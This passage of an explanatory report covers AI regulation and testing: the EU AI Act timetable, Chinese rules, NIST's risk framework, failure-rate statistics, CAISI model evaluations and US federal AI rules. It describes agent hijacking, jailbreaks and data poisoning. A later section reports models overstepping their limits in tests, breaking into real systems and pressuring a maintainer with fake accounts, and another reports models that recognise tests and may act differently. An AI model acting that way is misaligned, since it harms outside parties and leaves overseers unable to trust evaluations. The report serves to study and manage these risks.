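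Still, national authorities can investigate a false or careless self-assessment under the Act and impose penalties. The EU's AI Office supervises some systems directly, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can act on a complaint, inspect premises, fine a company and have a system withdrawn from the market. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can also obtain a system's documentation through the supervising authority. Someone who suspects that the recruitment software discriminates can therefore turn to more than one official body.

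### The current European timetable

Much of this does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

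- February 2025: the first eight bans take effect.
- August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models begin.
- August 2026: most of the Act's other rules begin to apply.
- 2 December 2026: the ninth ban takes effect, on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules apply to AI in the products covered by Annex I.

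The recruitment software would come under the rules in December 2027, and the X-ray program, as a medical device, in August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates generally do not have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

Companies also still lack most of the technical standards that would help them comply. A system that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated.

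Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has postponed the problem without fixing it. As of December 2026, the United States and the EU differ more in the duties that European law has scheduled than in those that companies already face.

### China's filing and labelling duties

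China has binding rules for particular services but no single AI statute like the EU's. Levy and Perl identify three main sets of rules. Rules from 2022 require companies to file recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Synthetic media rules from 2023 require labels on AI-generated content and checks on users' real names. Interim measures from the same year require generative AI services that can influence public opinion to undergo security assessments and adhere to "core socialist values".

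Under these rules, a system's risk depends mainly on its capacity to shape political discussion. A chatbot could give reliable answers and still break the rules if those answers were politically unacceptable. This focus on political discussion fits Guo and Zhang's description of China better than their word counts do, and it differs from both the AI RMF and the EU AI Act.

Despite this difference, specialists test some dangers in the same way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the AI Frontiers project's observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations of advanced models are moving closer to American and British ones and use some of the same methods. This overlap suggests that the things governments are regulating have something in common.

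## How is technical robustness tested, and what does a passed test show?

Testers in different countries use similar methods for advanced models, and those methods have the same limits. A passed test shows that a system performed well enough on a particular set of cases. It provides less evidence about rare failures, determined attackers and conditions that the testers did not include. In 2026, models from several companies entered real computer systems during tests, which showed that testers can also be wrong about the test conditions.

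### The Measure function as a procedure

Measure is the part of the AI RMF that deals with testing. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides it into 22 short statements of what an organisation should achieve. NIST does not present them as a checklist or a fixed sequence, but the company with the pneumonia program could work through the main ones in this order:

1. **Choose metrics.** The company starts with the most significant risks and records any that it will not or cannot measure. A missed case is probably the worst error here, so it would measure the share of pneumonia cases that the program finds, along with its false alarms.
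2. **Test under conditions like those of use.** It tries the program on the kinds of patients and scanners that customers have, and documents where the results may not carry over.
3. **Test for safety.** It shows that the remaining risk is within its risk tolerance and that the program can fail safely when someone uses it beyond its limits. It might feed in children's X-rays and count how often the program declines to assess them.
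4. **Test against attack.** It evaluates the program's security and resilience.
5. **Monitor after release.** It watches how the program behaves in hospitals, looks for new risks, and gives users and patients a way to report problems.

NIST also recommends checking whether the tests themselves work. It says regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, or both, so a company can follow this advice without using outside assessors.

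The Playbook, NIST's companion guide, has more specific suggestions. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists those for the safety step, which include stress tests under heavy load and beyond the system's known limitations, and tests that recreate the conditions of past incidents. The Playbook also warns that performance estimates are insufficient without a deeper understanding of the context of use, according to the copy in *MEASURE-2.3*, a page on the compliance website myctrl.tools.

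The AI RMF sets no minimum scores, so a reported pass usually means that a company's system met a target the company chose itself.

### Threats to robustness

Some threats to robustness don't involve an attacker. A hospital may replace its scanners, or a new disease may change how patients' lungs look. The program that reads the scans then receives data unlike its training data, and its accuracy can fall without any error message.

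NIST maintains a taxonomy of deliberate attacks, which gives testers and developers a common vocabulary. The latest version is the November draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Special Publication 2400-102 (Hamin, 2026). Like the earlier edition (NIST, 2025), it classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft adds a separate index of attacks on agents.

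| Threat | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed data | Conditions of use drift away from those in training | A hospital buys a new make of scanner |
| Evasion | An attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | Someone adds a faint pattern to an X-ray that a radiologist would not notice |
| Data poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data a model learns from | Someone slips mislabelled X-rays into a public collection |
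| Privacy breach | An attacker extracts confidential information through the model | Someone recovers details of a patient in the training data |
| Abuse | An attacker turns a system to a purpose its operator forbids | Someone words a request so that a chatbot helps with a scam |
| Agent hijacking | An attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads | An email tells an office assistant to send out its user's passwords |

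These threats require different tests. Running the X-ray program on images from a new scanner would reveal little about whether its training data was poisoned, because a poisoned model can still perform normally on ordinary inputs.

Testing against attack also has no natural stopping point. Vassilev proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, and NIST announced the proof that June. Guardrails are the constraints that stop a model from producing prohibited content. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems on the limits of what a finite set of rules can prove. A developer can add a rule to block each new attack, but some other prompt will still get past the enlarged set.

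The proof doesn't show attackers how to find the gap, and finding it could be very expensive. Vassilev recommends that developers search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make an attack cost more than attackers can afford. On this view, a security test is out of date as soon as someone finds a new attack.

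### The statistics of a clean result

Suppose the X-ray program makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have a 4.9% chance of such a clean result (0.99<sup>300</sup>). Statisticians usually rule out only those rates that would make the result less than 5% likely, so 1% is roughly the highest failure rate that the tests leave open. For n tests without a failure, that upper limit p comes from:

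(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The true failure rate may be much lower. But if it is 1%, a million uses will produce about 10,000 failures. To reduce the limit to ten failures in a million uses, the company would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

This method cannot show that a system has a very low failure rate. Showing by trial alone that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Aviation standards therefore also govern how engineers develop the software and trace each part of it to a requirement, as Levy and Perl describe. Engineers cannot inspect a large neural network in the same way.

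A low failure rate offers less protection against attackers because they can keep trying. If each attack has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). After 300 attempts, it is 95%. A failure rate that a hospital might accept for honest mistakes could be far too high for a system that anyone on the internet can attack.

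The tests must also be independent. Three hundred X-rays from 30 patients provide less evidence than one X-ray from each of 300 patients, because images of the same person resemble each other. Repeated testing can also mislead. If a company tests 20 versions of a program, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass all 300 tests. The company could then publish that result and leave out the rest.

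These figures apply only to the conditions tested. A system that passes all 300 tests on adults could still fail at any rate on children. With language models, even trivial changes can matter. Levy and Perl cite research by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

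The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models. NIST published the first report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in September 2025. Later reports covered other DeepSeek models, as well as models from Moonshot AI (the developer of Kimi) and Z.ai (the developer of GLM). All of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

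| Chinese model | Report | American models in the comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model led on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the leading American models |
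| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | Overall capability similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Leading American models | Well behind them in cyberattack tests, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

Most of the scores measure capability, which is how many tasks a model can solve. To combine them, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model i solves task j depends on the difference between the model's ability, θ<sub>i</sub>, and the task's difficulty, δ<sub>j</sub>:

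p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

CAISI scores ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied widely between fields, which a single overall score does not show. On three mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

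DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. It did worse in CAISI's tests, but only on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported. Some of these were private, so V4 Pro could not have learned the answers in training. But prior exposure to public tests cannot explain the whole gap, because the model also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of cybersecurity challenges. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose the ones that made V4 Pro look worst.

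The test setup also affects scores. CAISI acknowledges that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular software benchmark, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and computing budget. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

#### Tests of resistance to attack

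The reports also contain tests closer to what NIST means by robustness and security. In 2025 CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malicious software, all in a simulated environment. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents followed the instructions, because rates of 6% and 0.5% would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%. CAISI's result for jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's refusals, is easier to interpret because it includes both rates. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models complied with 8%.

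GLM-5.2 did much better the following year. CAISI planted attacks in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks for each scenario. None hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted attack for more rounds than other open-weight models, but for fewer than the closed American ones. The first test did not reveal this weakness. The second test was also narrow, covering one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

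#### Weaknesses in the comparisons

In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the security and safeguards of American models as the public receives them, including any filters their developers had added. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers and did not test their developers' online services, which may have their own filters. CAISI warns that testing those services might give different results. The comparison is fair for a company that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it without extra protection, but less fair for someone who uses Z.ai's website.

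The Commerce Department's role also invites suspicion, because the department both promotes American technology and oversees the office that tests foreign competitors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI's later reports are less one-sided. In them, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

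Small samples are a problem in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious type of break-in, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 41 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, if the flaws are typical of those an attacker would find.

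The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and gave no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows only that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access.

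### Dependable performance of a harmful task

In cyberattack tests, a high score is evidence of danger. A model that reliably breaks into computers on any network is robust in the sense that its performance holds up, but that reliability makes it more useful to a criminal. NIST's account of robustness also includes limiting harm to people in unexpected settings, which a benchmark that counts solved tasks does not measure.

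Safeguards against misuse need separate tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious questions CAISI asked about cyberattacks. It refused none of the ten tasks that required developing a working attack but stated no malicious purpose. Someone who saw only the first result could conclude that GLM-5.2 would not help an attacker. Users can also remove trained refusals from open-weight models.

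### The 2026 incidents during testing

A model can also do its assigned task well while going beyond the limits its operator intended. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

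The tests were supposed to run in a sealed simulation, but the models were connected to the open internet. A developer that had assessed safety only for a sealed simulation would have had no evidence about how the models would behave on the internet. The testers were at fault for the connection, but Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

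Other companies had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed the same of its own model, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

A test run that July by the UK AI Security Institute provides more evidence on the cause. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

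The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This suggests that correcting the false description of the conditions would not have been enough to prevent the attacks, at least for this model in this scenario. The model may also not have believed what the institute told it, since the replay was another test.

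In their voluntary practices for managing such incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in how engineers set up a system. They recommend limiting network access to a list of approved destinations, giving agents clear instructions about the limits of a task, and checking containment before restarting an agent after an incident. They also recommend preparing for "near-misses", in which an agent does not break its limits but presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. For example, a developer that found an open internet connection before its agent used it could learn from the mistake without affecting anyone outside.

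### Models that recognise tests

In the UK institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often wrote that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they behaved better, because they detected the test, or both. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra detected when it was being evaluated than in an earlier model, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

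Suppose a model breaks its operator's rules in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 900 of 1,000 tests, it will misbehave in about five of the other 100. The testers will measure a failure rate of 0.5%, one-tenth of the rate in real use. Running 100,000 tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

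Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid elsewhere. Anthropic's four incidents are consistent with this. A developer therefore cannot assume that test results are always too favourable, and needs to know what situation the model believed it was in.

### Better evaluation methods

Evaluation researchers can reply that many of these weaknesses are failures of particular tests. Private benchmarks reduce the chance that a model has already seen the answers. NIST is setting up a sequestered testbed, a closed environment where researchers can evaluate systems. Committing to a list of tests in advance limits selective reporting. The UK institute's replay changed one fact about a scenario and compared the results, which is a way to study whether a model's beliefs about its situation affect what it does.

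Levy and Perl propose a more formal procedure in which a public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies, so a company could not make its product look safe by narrowing the conditions itself. Testers then make many small random changes to an input and record how confident the model is in its strongest wrong answer each time. They use the distribution of those scores to calculate how often the model would give a wrong answer. They repeat this for many inputs and compute a margin of error for the average rate.

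For small networks, researchers can check the estimate against an exact count. Levy and Perl report a difference of less than 1% on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, and the estimate took under 16 minutes to compute instead of hours. That is impressive for a method that needs no access to the inside of the model, but even an error that small could be too large for certifying flight control. The method also assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution or can be mathematically adjusted to follow one, which is not true for every kind of data. It covers only random disturbances, so a certificate based on it would give a hospital no assurance against deliberate attacks.

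Monitoring after release can find some of the problems that tests miss, because it records what a system does in real use. The X-ray program's maker would learn that clinics were using the program on children, and monitoring might catch an agent that behaves well only in tests. By then, though, real people are exposed to the system's mistakes.

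## How does context decide which risks count?

A model's test scores stay the same when someone puts it to a new use, but the harm it can do may change completely, as it did when the clinic used the pneumonia program on children. This is why United States policy gives context a large role. The AI RMF leaves each organisation to describe its own context, but in some industries and within the federal government, the context of use triggers binding duties.

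### Safety in a setting

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of experts that advises the president. Its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) on AI safety states that safety "depends to a large extent on the context and the environment" of deployment. The committee was quoting *AI safety is not a model property*, an AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan spoke to the committee a week before the essay appeared in March 2024.

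Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email that tells an employee a deadline is near and asks them to open a link. The text is ordinary office prose, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email is never shown. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write a great many harmless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

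The committee quoted the essay but left out the passage's opening words, "With a few exceptions". One exception is child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. The essay is also mainly about misuse, and it says the argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and attacks on the model itself.

NAIAC drew on other researchers to make a broader claim. Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School defined a "sociotechnical system" as including both a technology and the organisations that design and deploy it. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University warned that people may miss a system's mistakes because they trust it too much. The committee also cited a 2023 survey by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, in which 86% of evaluations of generative AI dealt with what a system could do. Few examined how people used it or how it affected society.

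*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its setting. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that work on models is useless. Later evidence strengthens the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that a model cannot see the context, but an agent in 2026 can often open the link itself. Seeing the context may not be enough either, since Claude Mythos 5 attacked no less often in the UK institute's replay after testers told it that its target was real. The model could behave the same way in any setting where it has similar tools.

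### The Map function and risk tolerance

NIST divides Map, the AI RMF's function for context, into 18 statements under five headings. An organisation starts by recording the system's purpose, its likely users and setting, and the laws and expectations that apply. It describes the task, the limits of what the system knows and how people will oversee the output. It then weighs the expected benefits against the costs, checks components from other companies, and estimates the likelihood and size of each effect on people. By the end, it should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

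This work could have changed the X-ray program. If the maker had asked clinics how they planned to use it, some might have mentioned children or night shifts without a radiologist. Context also determines which mistakes matter most. In an emergency department, a missed case may be the worst error, while in mass screening of healthy people, false alarms could take up much of the doctors' time.

Under Map, the organisation should also document its risk tolerance, but NIST does not prescribe one. Two hospitals could agree that a program will miss one more case in every thousand than a radiologist would, make different decisions about buying it, and both follow the framework. There is good reason to allow this, because a rural hospital with no radiologist may gain more from an imperfect program than a city hospital with five. The weakness is that the hospital sets the tolerance for a risk its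 patients bear.

NIST does set an outer limit on the risk organisations should accept. Where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it recommends that they safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risk. Each organisation judges for itself when it has reached that limit.

### Profiles for particular uses

A profile adapts the AI RMF to a technology, sector or use. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, published in July 2024, lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. The risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, harmful bias and "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated falsehoods. Some writers still quote the April draft, which had 13 risks and more than 400 actions.

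This profile covers a technology across sectors, so it leaves much of the context unaddressed. An advertising agency and a hospital receive the same list of risks, even though confabulation might lose the agency a client and could lead to a wrong dose in the hospital.

In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which would cover a narrower group of settings. A concept note describes a planned profile and is not guidance for operators. GAO, the government's audit office, found that none of the earlier AI risk assessments that agencies had prepared for critical infrastructure sectors measured both the size of a harm and its probability. The agencies pointed out that they had only 90 days for their first assessments.

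To rank risks, an agency needs to know both how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. A water company's billing chatbot might fail every week with little effect. A program that controls chemical dosing might fail once in 20 years and poison a town. An agency that considered only probability would put the chatbot first, and one that considered only harm would not know how urgent the dosing problem was.

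### Medical devices

In medicine, context has legal force before a product reaches the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk devices for an intended use, which includes the device's purpose and may specify which patients it is for. Depending on the risk, the maker must show either that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market or that the device itself is safe and effective. A company authorised to sell the X-ray program for use in adults would normally have to return to the FDA before marketing it for children.

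The law restricts the maker more than the doctor. A doctor can generally use a legally marketed device for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed. The clinic may therefore have broken no device law by using the program on children, even though the company could not advertise it for that use.

Software changes more often than most devices, and a significant change can require a new review. In 2022 Congress gave makers another option, the predetermined change control plan. In it, the maker describes the changes it expects, how it will test each one and what risks they might create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission. For example, it could retrain the program on images from a third scanner, as long as the new version still found an agreed share of cases. It could not use the plan to change the program's intended use.

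Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not legally a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice and does not have to rely mainly on it. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, so the X-ray program remains a device, while a program that suggests treatments from a patient's written notes might not be one.

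### Automated vehicles

Carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards and do not need federal approval before selling them. Most scrutiny of automated driving comes later. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. If a maker or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the maker must recall the vehicles. States can also regulate where driverless cars operate.

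Engineers call the conditions for which they design an automated vehicle its operational design domain. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give road layout, speed limits and weather as examples. They call assessing safety in such a context "downstream" safety. They call work on general models "upstream" because it deals with dangers, such as a model evading human control, that do not depend on one application.

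Waymo's driverless taxis show how much the setting matters. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars kept running on city streets.

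Waymo also found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. That is strong evidence about ordinary driving, but too few of those miles were on closed freeways to affect the average much. California could address that weakness without taking the cars off every road. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that by 30 November Waymo had also issued two recalls, one of them without a fix.

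### High-impact AI in federal agencies

The federal government bases the duties for its own AI on how the AI is used. The current rules are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers access to jobs, housing, credit and government services, as well as health, infrastructure and sensitive government assets.

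OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact when they meet the principal-basis test. They include medical diagnosis, decisions on benefits, fraud detection, federal hiring and the identification of criminal suspects. An official can decide that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact, but must put the decision in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer. The rules on high-impact AI do not apply to intelligence agencies, and none of the memorandum applies to AI that is part of a national security system.

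An agency with a high-impact use of AI must follow seven minimum practices. Before deployment, it must test the AI and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the purpose, the data, the costs and the possible effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the AI, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must give people harmed by a decision access to human review and appeal, where appropriate, and give users and the public a way to submit feedback.

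An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not comply, with two main exceptions. First, the chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific use if following it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Second, pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies them, though agencies should still apply the practices where practicable.

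#### Changes from the Biden memorandum

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, but kept much of its structure, including impact assessments, testing, monitoring and the power to waive a practice.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
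| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Who can overrule a presumption | The chief AI officer personally, after a risk assessment | An appropriate official, in writing |
| Reporting that decision to OMB | Within 30 days | On request |
| Benefits and risks | No use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Agency documents benefits and impacts, and an official accepts the risk |
| Notice to the public | A separate minimum practice | No separate practice |
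| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under conditions |

The new definition also no longer mentions the climate or the environment, which the old definition of safety-impacting AI covered, as New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* notes. FedScoop found that the examples no longer included election integrity or the imitation of a person's voice or likeness without consent.

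Under M-24-10, agencies already had to apply the principal-basis test when deciding whether a use met the definitions, so Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) is only partly right to present the test as a change by the Trump administration. The list of presumed uses did change. Under M-24-10, a listed use was presumed risky if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, which is a lower bar than serving as a principal basis for it.

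#### The argument over "a principal basis"

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review is the justification for the decision. OPM did not claim that human oversight alone exempts a use, a claim that would have contradicted M-25-21.

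Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the guidance a positive step overall but objected to this part. An AI summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job even if a person makes the final choice. OMB's wording partly supports that objection. A decision can have more than one principal basis, and OMB recognises in the memorandum that there are risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision. But OMB also accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it.

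Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. She told FedScoop in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that this question would be easier to answer. It would also cover many minor uses, such as a search tool that finds the right form.

OPM's approach works only if officials have time for a real review. In October, an Agriculture Department IT official said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency that loses reviewers may therefore have to treat more of its AI as high-impact, with fewer people to carry out the minimum practices.

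### Compliance with the federal rules

The main public evidence comes from agencies' inventories of their AI uses. In the 2025 inventories, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, and Brookings counted 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact. In 2024, agencies flagged 351 uses (16.5%) under the two older labels.

The fall in the share is not good evidence that agencies are avoiding the rules. NASA reported 425 uses in 2025, up from 18, mostly because it began to include research projects. Only one of the 425 was high-impact, and without NASA the government-wide share would be about 14%. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years, and about 85% of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 kept a high-impact label. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement, and newly labeled eight as high-impact.

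The Department of Health and Human Services listed nearly 450 AI uses and called two of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The Department of Veterans Affairs called 59% of its uses high-impact. The health department's individual decisions are more troubling. One planned tool would read scholarship essays and "do the first cut at scoring", yet the department did not even list it as presumed high-impact. The department may have had good reasons for some of its decisions, but its published explanations were too short for outsiders to check.

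Brookings found that the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. Most agencies had compiled the inventories before the April 2026 deadline, and an empty field can mean that an agency did the work without reporting it, so the figure is a better measure of transparency than of safety.

#### The April 2026 deadline

When the deadline passed, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results:

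- The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.
- The Labor Department said that it had paused or ended every use that fell short.
- NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no independent review.
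- The Energy Department changed two deployed uses from high-impact to not high-impact, which removed the duty to follow the practices.
- The Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and several others had published no update.

The rules had some effect, since agencies withdrew tools. They also gave agencies a reason to reclassify a tool instead of changing its safeguards. Waivers were rare. The Energy Department waived independent review for a search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the tool did not need a waiver because the department had classified it as not high-impact.

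Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July. It moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot", a status that can exempt the tool from the practices. It also deleted the tool's entries on safeguards without giving a reason, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Other changes reduced the risk to the public or made it more visible. The department retired a program that had, since 2019, scored how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond, and it reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact.

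The Small Business Administration ran an AI pilot to find fraud in pandemic loans, and its managers said the use was not high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general disagreed. OMB's list of high-impact uses includes both loans and fraud detection, which supports the inspector general's view. As a pilot, the program might still have been exempt from the minimum practices. But the agency had left it out of its AI inventory, so the public could not have known to question the managers' decision.

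### One model in three jobs

Suppose a federal department pays disability benefits and runs hospitals. It buys access to one language model and uses it to draft press releases, sort benefit claims and advise hospital staff. Each use involves different duties.

| Use | Does OMB presume it to be high-impact? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting press releases | No | List the use in the inventory and follow the department's policy on generative AI |
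| Sorting benefit claims | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for decisions on benefits | All seven minimum practices, including human review and appeal where appropriate |
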